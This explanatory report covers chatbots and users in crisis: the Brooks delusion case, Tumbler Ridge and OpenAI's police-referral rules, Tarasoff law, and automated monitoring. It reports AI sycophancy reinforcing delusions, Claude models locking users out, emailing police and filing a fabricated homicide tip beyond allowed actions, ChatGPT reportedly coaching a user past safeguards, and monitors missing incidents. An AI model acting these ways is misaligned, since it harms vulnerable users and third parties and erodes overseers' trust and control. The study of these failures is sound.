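Brooks's 50 reality checks were an accidental experiment on whether a model can assess a conversation it is part of when asked. If each check had independently had a 10% chance of getting an honest answer, the chance of 50 reassurances in a row would have been about 1 in 200. The answers were evidently not independent. Each one drew on a conversation that contained all the earlier reassurances, so Brooks could learn very little by asking again.

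For the story in DT Next, New York Times reporters tested whether other models would have done better. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from several points in the conversation, each with fewer than 20 messages of context, and asked the models to write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, they confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

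Gemini rejected the theory when Brooks described it in a first message, but went along with it when the message came in the middle of a conversation where the theory was already treated as true. The comparison is imperfect. Brooks was having doubts when he wrote to Gemini and may have described the theory more sceptically than he had to ChatGPT, and the two tests may not have used the same version of Gemini. But the difference is large enough that the preceding text probably matters more than the brand of chatbot.

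Larger experiments use invented users. *The Psychogenic Machine*, a 2025 study by Au Yeung and colleagues summarised by McGill University, tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each. In each script, the user's delusion grows and moves towards a harmful act. The models offered a safety intervention, such as suggesting professional help, in only about a third of the turns that called for one, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never offered any. People in this state rarely announce it, and the models did worse when the scripts only hinted at the delusion than when the user stated it outright.

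Newer models seem considerably better. In the October 2025 post that estimated how many users were in trouble, OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 92% of difficult conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar problems, against 27% for the previous version. That result came from OpenAI's own automated test. Clinicians found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because they use different baselines and graders, but the clinicians' figure is the better guide to how a model would now treat someone like Brooks.

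All of these tests were far shorter than his conversation, which ran to more than 5,000 exchanges. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) used 56 conversations of 20 turns each, longer than most but still less than half a per cent of the length of his. It also improved on earlier work by comparing how the models behaved in the ordinary chat interface and through the API, the connection that developers' programs use. Real conversations of this kind take place in the chat interface, where researchers almost never test. The New York Times's experiment used the API.

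A July 2026 lawsuit suggests that a model may carry on even when the user names the problem. According to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026), Michael Lines alleges that ChatGPT drew him into a religious mania that ended in a suicide attempt. In the logs, ChatGPT persisted after he told it he was worried he was being delusional. He also alleges that it tried to draw him back in when he logged on again days later, after waking up in hospital.

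### A second model reading the log

A separate model that reads the conversation has two advantages over the chatbot. It wrote none of the text, and it is asked to assess the conversation instead of replying to it. The New York Times asked Claude and Gemini to continue the conversation, which made them participants. A monitoring model would get the same messages with a question such as "Does this user show signs of losing touch with reality?" Adler's exercise was close to this, since the OpenAI and MIT classifiers ask a language model questions about a conversation. In his sample, they repeatedly detected what the chatbot had missed.

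Researchers already depend on this method. Wong's *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* describes an MIT project that turned 18 reported cases into more than 2,000 simulated scenarios and had another model analyse all of them. Having people read that much text would cost too much. But the judging model may share the chatbot's faults. A model trained to treat users' ideas as impressive may do the same when it analyses someone else's log. If models also supply the scenarios, this error could go unnoticed unless people check a sample.

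Anthropic has carried out a much larger review, though it covered Claude's conduct in tests and training, not users' chats. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company searched for more cases after learning that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access, and a fourth incident later turned up among them. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and narrowed these to 9.2 million by looking for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those, found the four known incidents again and found nothing else as serious.

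A model can evidently read transcripts on the scale that a chatbot company would need. The 9.2 million transcripts are not far short of the 13.6 million accounts a week that the hypothetical classifier with 99% specificity flagged in the Raine example. It is much less certain how much the model misses. Finding four incidents that the company already knew about is a weak test of sensitivity, and the earlier miss happened because nobody had given the model the right transcripts. In a post that Santa Clara University quotes, Adler warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish materials that "reflect positively" on them. Anthropic's account is more believable than most in this respect because it includes the search that failed.

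For users' chats, the main benefit would be fewer false alarms for human reviewers. Only 12% of the hypothetical classifier's flags were correct. Suppose a second model reads the flagged conversations, keeps 90% of the correct flags and removes 95% of the false ones. That leaves about 1.46 million correct flags and 600,000 false ones, so 71% are correct. If the second model removed only half of the false flags, 20% of the remaining flags would be correct. This may be more realistic, because the conversations the classifier wrongly flagged are the ones a second model is most likely to get wrong too. In both cases, the system would catch 81% of the people at risk instead of 90%.

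### A model that can make a report

Both arrangements still need a way to tell someone. Jared Moore, a Stanford computer scientist who studies delusional spirals, told Stanford HAI that chatbots lack ways to slow such a conversation down or route an unstable person toward help. A developer could add a way to report a conversation by giving the model a tool, which is a function the model calls by writing a request in a set format. Ordinary software then carries out the request, for example by placing the conversation in a queue for human review, and returns a result. That software could also show the user a reference number, which would have given Brooks a confirmation that ChatGPT could not invent, or at least one he could check.

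The experiments on models with such tools mostly concern corporate wrongdoing, so they provide little evidence of how a model would treat a distressed user, but they do show how readily a model may act outside the conversation. In tests for *Anthropic's System Card* (2025), the technical document for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic put the model in invented situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it control of a computer and told it to take initiative or act boldly. The model frequently took bold action, sometimes locking users out of systems or emailing the press and the police. Anthropic warned that this could go wrong if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

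*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* by Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used a wider range of staged misconduct and found that the rate of reporting varied greatly between model families. Instructing models to act morally raised the rate substantially, while giving them more complicated tasks or a clear set of other things to do lowered it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on chatbots to report misconduct, because a company that rewrites a few lines of its instructions might unintentionally change how many people its chatbot reports.

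In July 2026, during one of Anthropic's automated tests, a model sent a false report to a real police force. No user had confided in the model, and nobody had asked it to look for danger. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model came to a page about an unsolved killing, with a form for tips to the Philadelphia police. It filled in the form as if it were a witness and submitted it, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

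Anthropic's instructions had ruled out buying things, signing in or opening accounts, giving personal details and making destructive submissions, but they did not ban filling in forms altogether. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the cases found so far as having minimal real-world impact. The tip stayed in the website's records, marked as spam, and never reached the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

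The delay in finding the tip is as worrying as the tip itself. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and they called the delay "unacceptable". Almost three weeks before it found the tip, Anthropic had published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts. That search was for break-ins, and a false tip may not have counted as serious enough, but this is a general weakness of automated readers, which tend to find only what someone thought to ask for. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

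A single incident among an unknown number of test runs can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot with a proper reporting tool would raise a false alarm, but it does show that a model can make a report without such a tool. Any model that can fill in web forms can already reach the police, and it can make up evidence as fluently as ChatGPT made up Brooks's flags. The spam filter prevented harm this time, but it would be just as likely to stop a true warning, so a model meant to report real danger needs a recipient who expects its reports.

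### What the developers' rules allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that discourage their models from contacting outsiders on their own initiative. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec lists goals that a model must not pursue for their own sake, including acting as an enforcer of laws or morality, for example by whistleblowing. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that reporting severe human misconduct to an outside party could in principle be right once other options have run out. But it says Claude should basically rule out unauthorised reporting for now, on the grounds that Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm and that society has no arrangements for receiving such reports.

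The word "unauthorised" matters because the constitution lets Claude report a certain kind of concern through a designated channel if someone with the authority to permit this has done so. Both documents therefore rule out a model deciding for itself to email a user's mother, but neither prevents a company from building a reporting tool and telling its model when to use it.

The best argument for giving models such a tool is speed. A model can react while the user is still typing, whereas company staff must find and read the conversation before reporting the user to the police. A model could also ask a follow-up question before reporting, which neither a classifier nor a reviewer can do. A user who says they were describing a character in their novel might then avoid a false alarm, although someone with something to hide could say the same.

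But a flawed model may repeat the same mistake across millions of conversations before anyone finds out, whereas a person who misjudges a case makes one mistake. People could also exploit chatbot reporting. A user could claim that a neighbour was planning an attack, or pretend to be someone else in crisis, to get the chatbot to make a report. Users who knew that the chatbot might report them would also probably tell it less. According to her mother, Rottenberg may have kept quiet with her therapist for that reason.

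The danger also depends on who receives the report. Nolan recounts the case of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with schizoaffective and bipolar disorders who came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT. In April 2025 he told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood" and to provoke police into shooting him. ChatGPT seemed to encourage him at first, then urged him to seek help. The same day, his father called the police after an altercation, hoping for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead. A chatbot making such a call would know far less about the household than Taylor's father did, and perhaps nothing about how the local police respond to a mental health call.

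These objections are strong against a model that contacts the police or a relative without asking. They are much weaker against one that passes a conversation to the company's own reviewers, where a mistake means the user loses some privacy and a reviewer loses a few minutes. They hardly apply when the user has asked for the report. Brooks had asked repeatedly, and he didn't need secrecy to protect him from anyone. A tool limited to requests like his would miss people who are still deluded, as he was for three weeks, but it would be easy to build, and the company would have little excuse for ignoring the reports.

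## Tumbler Ridge: an account reviewed and banned but not reported to police

ChatGPT promised Allan Brooks a human review that it had no power to arrange, but OpenAI staff did review the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. In June 2025, they read what she had written to ChatGPT about gun violence, argued over whether to tell the police, and banned her account without doing so. About eight months later she killed eight people. Detection and review had both worked, so the dispute since then has been about what standard OpenAI should have applied when deciding whether to report her, and whether the law required it to.

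### From the flag to the shooting

The public learned of the review from The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Over several days, according to people familiar with the matter, Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence, and an automated system flagged her posts. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some took the posts as a sign of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to. Fortune (2026) later wrote that a dozen staffers debated alerting police and decided against it. That summary doesn't separate the employees who wanted a report from the leaders who refused one, a distinction that much of the litigation is about.

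OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed the outline in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). After a human review, OpenAI decided that the account had broken its usage policies but did not warrant a referral, meaning a report to the police on the company's own initiative.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. Nine people died, including Van Rootselaar, and about two dozen others were hurt. Some early reports gave the number of deaths as ten. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), who police the town, corrected this the next day because one person they had believed dead had survived, CTV News reported. Two days later, B.C. RCMP's *Investigative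 update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) referred to autopsies on "the eight victims and the suspect". Some accounts call the assistant a teacher or the half-brother a stepbrother, but the count is the same.

OpenAI contacted the RCMP after learning of the shooting, a police spokesman confirmed to the Vancouver Sun. The company has also admitted that Van Rootselaar had a second account besides the banned one. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but found the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and that it gave the account to the police. O'Leary did not explain how Van Rootselaar got past that system, when she opened the account or what she wrote there.

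Outsiders still can't judge how alarming the June conversations were, because "scenarios involving gun violence" could describe a threat to a real school or grim fiction. In the autumn, the magazine Mother Jones published parts of conversations it attributed to her, including one in which ChatGPT reportedly advised her on how to get around its safeguards. OpenAI fought to keep the logs secret, but a judge has ordered their release, with some redactions, on 8 December.

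### What counted as dangerous enough

In June 2025, OpenAI's rule allowed a referral to police only for a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", a company spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal. "Credible" excluded fiction, bluster and fantasy, "imminent" excluded threats with no date, and "to others" excluded suicide. A ban required only a breach of the usage policies. OpenAI judged that Van Rootselaar's account met the standard for a ban but not for a referral, so it banned the account and did not report it to police.

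OpenAI set the bar so high because, it told the Journal, it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family. It told BetaKit, in *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, that "overenforcement" can be distressing for young people in particular. Alex Taylor's death shows how badly a police visit can go, so the concern is serious even if it may sound like an excuse after eight deaths. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, added that platforms like ChatGPT carry a vast amount of material that might suggest a risk of harm, some of it from people with mental health problems, and that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of it.

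O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases, and reviewers could refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI repeated this in its public policy statement of 28 April 2026. The risk must still be imminent and credible, but reviewers need less evidence to judge that it is.

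This change is sensible, because a person planning an attack has no reason to tell a chatbot every part of the plan. But a reviewer who no longer needs a target, a weapon or a date must infer imminence from other signs, such as tone, repetition or a sudden interest in practical matters. OpenAI has not published what its reviewers look for. Two careful people could disagree about the same log under the new wording, much as the dozen employees did under the old one.

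The looser rule seems to have come in before the shooting, since O'Leary wrote in February that OpenAI had worked with experts on its criteria "several months ago". Global News asked the company exactly when the changes took effect and did not get an answer. If the rule was in place by, say, December, then OpenAI held a closed file that met its new standard for calling the police, and nobody reopened it. A rule change that applies only to new flags leaves earlier decisions in place. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. According to Osman (2026), he said Altman had told him such reassessments were already under way.

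### Testing the claim for hindsight

O'Leary wrote that under the looser criteria OpenAI would report Van Rootselaar's first account to the police if it found the account now. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the equivalent assurance to his government "cold comfort", according to Associated Press (2026). The assurance is also weak evidence that the new rule is better, because the people who reached this conclusion knew what Van Rootselaar had done. Since Baruch Fischhoff's experiments in the 1970s, psychologists have found that people who know how events turned out overestimate how predictable they were. OpenAI also had a strong incentive to say that its new procedure would have worked, because ministers were demanding an explanation.

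A fair test of the new rule would hide the outcome from reviewers. OpenAI could remove the name from the June log, mix it with logs from 500 other accounts that it banned for violent content that summer, and give them all to reviewers who had not worked on the case. If they referred ten accounts, including hers, the rule would look effective. If they referred 300, including hers, the result would show only that the rule was loose enough to flag most of the accounts. The test will be much harder to run after 8 December, when the logs become public and reviewers could recognise them. Solomon's reassessment could provide part of the answer if OpenAI disclosed how many old cases it now thinks it should have reported.

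Hindsight doesn't explain everything, though, because some employees wanted to call the police in June 2025, before they knew what would happen. Their alarm is better evidence than anything the company concluded afterwards. Its weight depends on how often staff pressed for a referral in cases that came to nothing, which OpenAI hasn't said. If this was the only time that year, the leaders overrode a rare and serious warning, but if staff did so every week, the case would have looked like one of dozens of false alarms until February.

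Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after the ban, so the leaders may have applied their rule correctly if "imminent" has its ordinary meaning. The new rule keeps the word. To refer her under it, reviewers would have had to stretch "imminent" to cover most of a year or wrongly expect an attack soon. Someone who thinks OpenAI should have reported her in June is in effect asking for a different test, such as a serious chance of violence at any time.

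A report to police might not have stopped her. Officers had already visited the household several times, including for mental health calls, and had once confiscated firearms, but they laid no charges and eventually returned the guns, according to CJNY FM. A referral in June might have led to one more similar visit. B.C. RCMP also found that police had never seized the main gun used at the school and that its origin was unknown, so seizing the household's known guns again might not have been enough.

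On the other hand, OpenAI had days of writing about gun violence but presumably knew nothing of the police visits or the firearms, while the police knew about those but not about the writing. An officer who knew all of this might have searched the house, sought to keep guns out of it, or pressed for a psychiatric assessment. The chance to combine what each side knows is the strongest practical reason for referral. It applies even when the chat is ambiguous, because the recipient may know something that resolves the ambiguity.

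To account for doubts about the police, the break-even rule from the Raine case, c/(b + c), becomes c/(eb + c), where b is the good done by a correct flag and e is the chance that the police can prevent the attack. Suppose that preventing a school shooting does 10,000 times as much good as a needless police visit does harm, and that the police succeed one time in ten. A referral is then worthwhile if at least one such user in 1,001 would otherwise attack. These numbers are invented, and c should include the visits that end like Taylor's and the users who stop confiding in anything. Even so, a case that worried a dozen professionals could plausibly meet such a low threshold, and requiring an imminent threat would exclude it.

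### The lawsuits

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in March 2026, alleging that the company knew the shooter was planning a mass attack (Associated Press, *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*, 2026). The main litigation is in the federal court in San Francisco. On 29 April, that court received seven suits over people killed or injured. On 2 September, 30 people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, also sued. The province of British Columbia sued on 21 September.

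The April suits accuse OpenAI of negligently failing to warn the police, aiding and abetting the shooting, and supplying a defective product. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the family of Maya Gebala, a badly injured 12-year-old, alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". Newsday reported that her suit also seeks a court order requiring OpenAI to keep banned violent users off ChatGPT and to alert the police when its systems identify a "real-world risk of violence".

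The September suits give more detail about what happened inside OpenAI. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports the allegation that the company's investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. The plaintiffs say that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the recommendation and that Altman ratified the decision. They make the claim about Lehane and Altman "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. British Columbia likewise alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff. Its allegation is based on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*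 (2026), so the two sets of allegations may not be independent.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the original referral decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations considerations play no role. His statement is consistent with the less dramatic version, in which investigators recommended a referral and someone in Kwon's part of the company rejected it. That would still matter to a jury, but a disagreement over a threshold is easier to defend than a decision to protect the company's image.

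Altman had apologised to the town in April, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", but OpenAI has contested the lawsuits. Eby said in September that the company had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Later that month OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. Its lawyers argue that any legal action should be heard in British Columbia, according to Proctor (2026) in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The province apparently disagrees, since it filed its own suit in California. It wants damages towards recovery costs, including a replacement school and mental health care, and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations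 that could lead to violence.

In a separate case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It will be harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known about Tumbler Ridge, where its staff had read the conversations and discussed whether to contact the police.

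The only significant ruling on Tumbler Ridge so far concerns whether the shooter's chat logs should be public. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal the logs in full, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found that the company had shown no compelling reason to outweigh public access, and noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for sealing. Passages about weapons and explosives will stay out of the release. Corley also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. That could matter beyond this case, because a company that can't use the Act to keep logs out of court will also find it harder to cite it as a reason for not calling the police.

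The release should quickly narrow one dispute. In a statement on the families' lawsuits, the B.C. government (2026) referred to "explicit, flagged threats", while O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had seen no credible and imminent planning. Both descriptions could be accurate if Van Rootselaar threatened people without saying when or how. As of 5 December, no reported ruling had decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty to act on what it read.

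### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

American law generally doesn't require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. The best-known exception comes from California. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police and asked them to help have Poddar committed. Officers questioned Poddar, thought him rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then decided not to try again to commit him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

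Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist can owe a duty to a person who is not their patient. The duty requires a special relationship, here the one between therapist and patient. It arises when the therapist concludes that the patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, or fails to conclude this where a competent professional would have. The therapist must then take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Although this is commonly called the duty to warn, it may mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else that the circumstances require.

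The Tumbler Ridge families say OpenAI should have reported the account to the police. In the Tarasoff case, the psychologist did report Poddar to the police, but the report did not save Tarasoff. The court also held that the campus officers had no duty to warn her, even though they knew of the threat and had questioned Poddar, because they had no special relationship with either of them.

Later law narrowed the *Tarasoff* duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The same court found no duty to warn, since he had named no particular child. A 1985 California statute limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and it protects a therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell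 both the victim and the police. California's courts have also declined to extend the duty to a patient's risk of suicide, so *Tarasoff* would have given little help to the parents of Sophie Rottenberg or Adam Raine. Some other states require therapists to act, while others only permit it.

Even a therapist might therefore have had no duty to report Van Rootselaar. Under *Thompson*, there was probably no duty if she wrote about shooting people in general. But if she named her old school or people in it, the victims were probably identifiable enough for a duty to apply.

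Research on how *Tarasoff* affected therapy is limited and somewhat contradictory. In *Tarasoff, Myth and Reality* (1984), Daniel Givelber and colleagues surveyed nearly 3,000 therapists in several US cities. Most knew of the case, but many wrongly believed that it always required a warning. Renée Binder and Dale McNiel interviewed psychiatry residents in San Francisco for a study published in 1996. Most of those who had given warnings reported that doing so had little effect on their relationship with the patient, or even a good one. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study relied on the clinicians' own impressions and could not include patients who never came because they feared being reported.

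The economist Griffin Edwards, in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), compared homicide rates between states as they adopted different duty-to-warn laws at different times, and estimated that mandatory laws raised homicides by 5%. He suggested that some dangerous people avoid treatment when they know a therapist must report them. That is plausible, but an effect this large is hard to believe. Therapy patients and people deterred from therapy by such a law commit only a small share of homicides, so their violence would have to increase enormously to raise the total by 5%. States also adopted these laws during decades when homicide rates were changing for many other reasons. Still, no comparable study has found that the laws saved lives, which should concern anyone who wants to copy them.

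### Should a chatbot company have the same duty?

Some of the court's reasons for imposing a duty on therapists also apply to a company like OpenAI, and one applies more strongly, because the company holds the whole log while a therapist, like Rottenberg's, knows only what the patient chooses to say. OpenAI also employs people to judge whether users are dangerous, consults mental health experts on hard cases and tells the public that it reports imminent threats. It can hardly argue that work it already does is impossible. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that mandatory reporting laws are needed because the company can't be trusted to decide for itself.

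OpenAI doesn't have the relationship with its users that a therapist has with patients. A therapist meets the patient, asks questions, watches the answers and can arrange more sessions, medication or a hospital bed. OpenAI's reviewers see text from someone they have never met, and no profession has set a standard for judging danger from a chat log. A therapist might have a few dozen patients, so one who misread *Tarasoff* as an order to warn everyone could do only limited damage. ChatGPT has more than a billion users, and a company with the same fear of lawsuits could send the police thousands of names a week to protect itself.

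Michael Geist, who teaches internet law at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would hesitate to ask Google to watch their emails and report what it found, and that he saw no significant difference between that and monitoring chatbots. But Google doesn't write the replies to its users' emails, whereas ChatGPT writes the other side of the conversation and may have encouraged the plan. That is a good reason to expect more of OpenAI than of an email provider, although it supports a duty to make ChatGPT respond well at least as strongly as a duty to call the police. Geist thought OpenAI's high threshold sounded "quite reasonable", and Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argued for requiring companies to disclose their standards.

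The hardest choice in drafting such a duty is whether to cover only dangers a company knows about or also those it should have known about. If the duty begins only when a human reviewer reads a conversation, the safest legal course is to employ fewer reviewers. The case against OpenAI now centres on the dozen employees who argued about Van Rootselaar, and a company that never reviewed conversations would have no such employees. *Tarasoff* avoided this problem by covering dangers that a competent therapist would have recognised. The same standard for chatbots would push companies to search every conversation for danger, which is a lot of surveillance to impose through a negligence suit.

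A narrower duty seems more defensible. When trained staff have read a conversation and concluded that the user poses a serious danger to other people, the company should have to take reasonable steps to protect them, and answer in court if it doesn't. A legislature could separately set how much monitoring a company must do, so that no company gains by monitoring less. On the families' version of events, OpenAI would have breached this duty in June 2025. On Kwon's version it might not have, because the staff were alarmed but the company never concluded that the danger was serious enough. A court would then have to decide whose judgement counts. It should probably be the investigators', since otherwise an executive could escape the duty by disagreeing with them. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University's law school, who doubts that lawsuits should regulate speech at all, would object even to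 this narrower duty. He told NPR that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear and that strict rules could make chatbots less useful to people who need them.

### What a ban achieves

OpenAI did ban Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. A ban takes away a tool that may be helping with a plan, and it shows the user that someone has noticed, which might make a wavering person hesitate. It also protects the company from being accused of knowingly serving a would-be killer. Nobody seems to have measured whether bans prevent violence, and this one delayed Van Rootselaar only until she opened another account.

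According to CP24 (2026), the families allege that deactivating the account was misleading because OpenAI gave users clear instructions on creating new ones. OpenAI may have had an ordinary reason for the instructions, since most people who lose an account have done nothing violent. But to keep a banned person out permanently, a company has to know who its users are. It could compare payment details, devices and writing habits, though a determined person can change all of these. Or it could require identity documents from everyone, including people who want to ask about depression anonymously.

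Banning a user, even successfully, makes her harder to monitor. A company that counts flags over time or carries notes from one chat to the next attaches them to an account. If she returns under another name, the count restarts at zero and a reviewer sees a first offence. If she doesn't return, the company can't tell whether she has calmed down, moved to another company's chatbot, or switched to a model that runs on her own computer and leaves no log with anyone. The ban also removes any chance the chatbot had of talking her down.

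The alternative to a ban is to leave the account open, refuse anything that would help with violence and have a reviewer check the conversations every week. The reviewer would keep seeing new evidence, which might have shown OpenAI whether Van Rootselaar's interest in gun violence was fading or turning into preparation. But a private company would be secretly watching a person, possibly a minor, for months on a suspicion too weak to report. If she attacked anyway, lawyers would ask why the company had let her keep using the product. Few companies would choose to do this, and it's not obvious that the public should want them to.

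A ban is therefore a poor substitute for a referral, though it can reasonably accompany one. If the police have the log, they can still act after the company has stopped watching. When OpenAI bans a user for violence and decides not to report them, it loses sight of that person and nobody else is alerted. It should treat the ban as its last chance to pass on what it knows, and get a second opinion on the referral before closing the account. If it later loosens its threshold for referral, as it did within months of banning Van Rootselaar, it should review the banned accounts first, because those users can no longer trigger a new flag under their old names.

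## OpenAI's human reviewers and police referrals in 2026

When OpenAI staff argued over Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, the company had said little publicly about how it handled such cases. It described its procedure more fully on 28 April 2026, the day before seven Tumbler Ridge lawsuits reached the federal court in San Francisco. Six months later, it said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. The procedure looks sensible on paper, but how well it works depends on whether OpenAI has enough people to carry it out and on what happens after they contact the police. The company has disclosed very little about either.

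### From a flag to a referral

Most cases start with software. Besides classifiers, OpenAI uses blocklists, "reasoning models" that work through a problem in steps, and hash-matching, which turns a file into a short code and compares it with the codes of known files. Hash-matching works well for illegal images already in circulation because it only needs to recognise copies. It can't do much to detect threats, because someone planning violence writes new sentences. To detect those, OpenAI needs programs that interpret text, which produce far more false positives.

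A person can also start a case. In its 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI said that its investigators search for particular kinds of abuse, such as fraud, and that it accepts reports from outsiders. These reports should be valuable, because a worried friend might know something that no classifier could. But *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that the group flagged 20 harmful ChatGPT answers to OpenAI in September 2025 and got one reply, which did not address the harmful content. Those reports concerned ChatGPT's answers rather than a person in danger, and OpenAI may have acted on some without replying. Still, Allan Brooks was also unsuccessful with the support team, and a relative who sends in a screenshot shouldn't expect a quick response.

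Trained reviewers then read the flagged conversation in context, working in secure systems under confidentiality rules. In August 2025, OpenAI said that "a small team" handled threats to others and could ban accounts themselves. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people also read chats to improve the models, but that is a different job. In its April account, OpenAI did not say how many reviewers it has, whether any are trained in assessing threats, or which languages they read. A reviewer who depends on machine translation may not be able to tell a threat from a figure of speech.

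Reviewers can dismiss a case, give it a low priority, escalate it or ban the user. When they find a bannable offence, OpenAI tries to cut off access immediately, close the user's other accounts and stop new ones, which it failed to do with Van Rootselaar. Escalation leads to a longer investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against a set of criteria. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. Since some time after the Van Rootselaar ban, it has interpreted "imminent and credible" more loosely.

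As OpenAI describes the procedure, nobody asks the user what they meant, although a psychologist assessing a threat would normally start with that question. OpenAI has a reason not to have reviewers ask, since the question would warn a user who was planning violence and would also alarm people who meant no harm. ChatGPT could ask instead during the conversation, and the reviewer could then read the answer.

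A banned user can appeal. OpenAI says it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", but a review should also be able to reverse it. The appeal is the user's first chance to explain themselves, so a reviewer may learn more from it than from the original flag. OpenAI describes no appeal against a police referral, and a user may never learn of the referral if the police decide not to visit. Telling the user beforehand could defeat the purpose, but telling them a year later, once the police had closed the matter, usually wouldn't. It would also let people complain about mistakes that OpenAI might otherwise never hear about.

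### Too many chats for the team

In the Pulitzer Center's story about the review team, a former reviewer named Sarah felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. Her former colleagues have millions of messages to search through, and according to the story's headline, their reading comes "too late to help".

Even a slightly understaffed team keeps falling further behind. If ten reviewers each read 100 conversations a day, at just under five minutes each, and 1,100 flagged conversations arrive daily, the backlog grows by 100 a day. After 90 days it stands at 9,000, and if the team reads in order of arrival, each new conversation waits nine days, while a suicidal crisis can come and go in an afternoon. If the team read the newest first, most conversations would be reviewed promptly, but 100 a day would never be reviewed. Reading the highest-scoring first is probably best, but the classifier's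 scores would then determine which conversations go unread, and the last image Adam Raine uploaded allegedly scored 0%.

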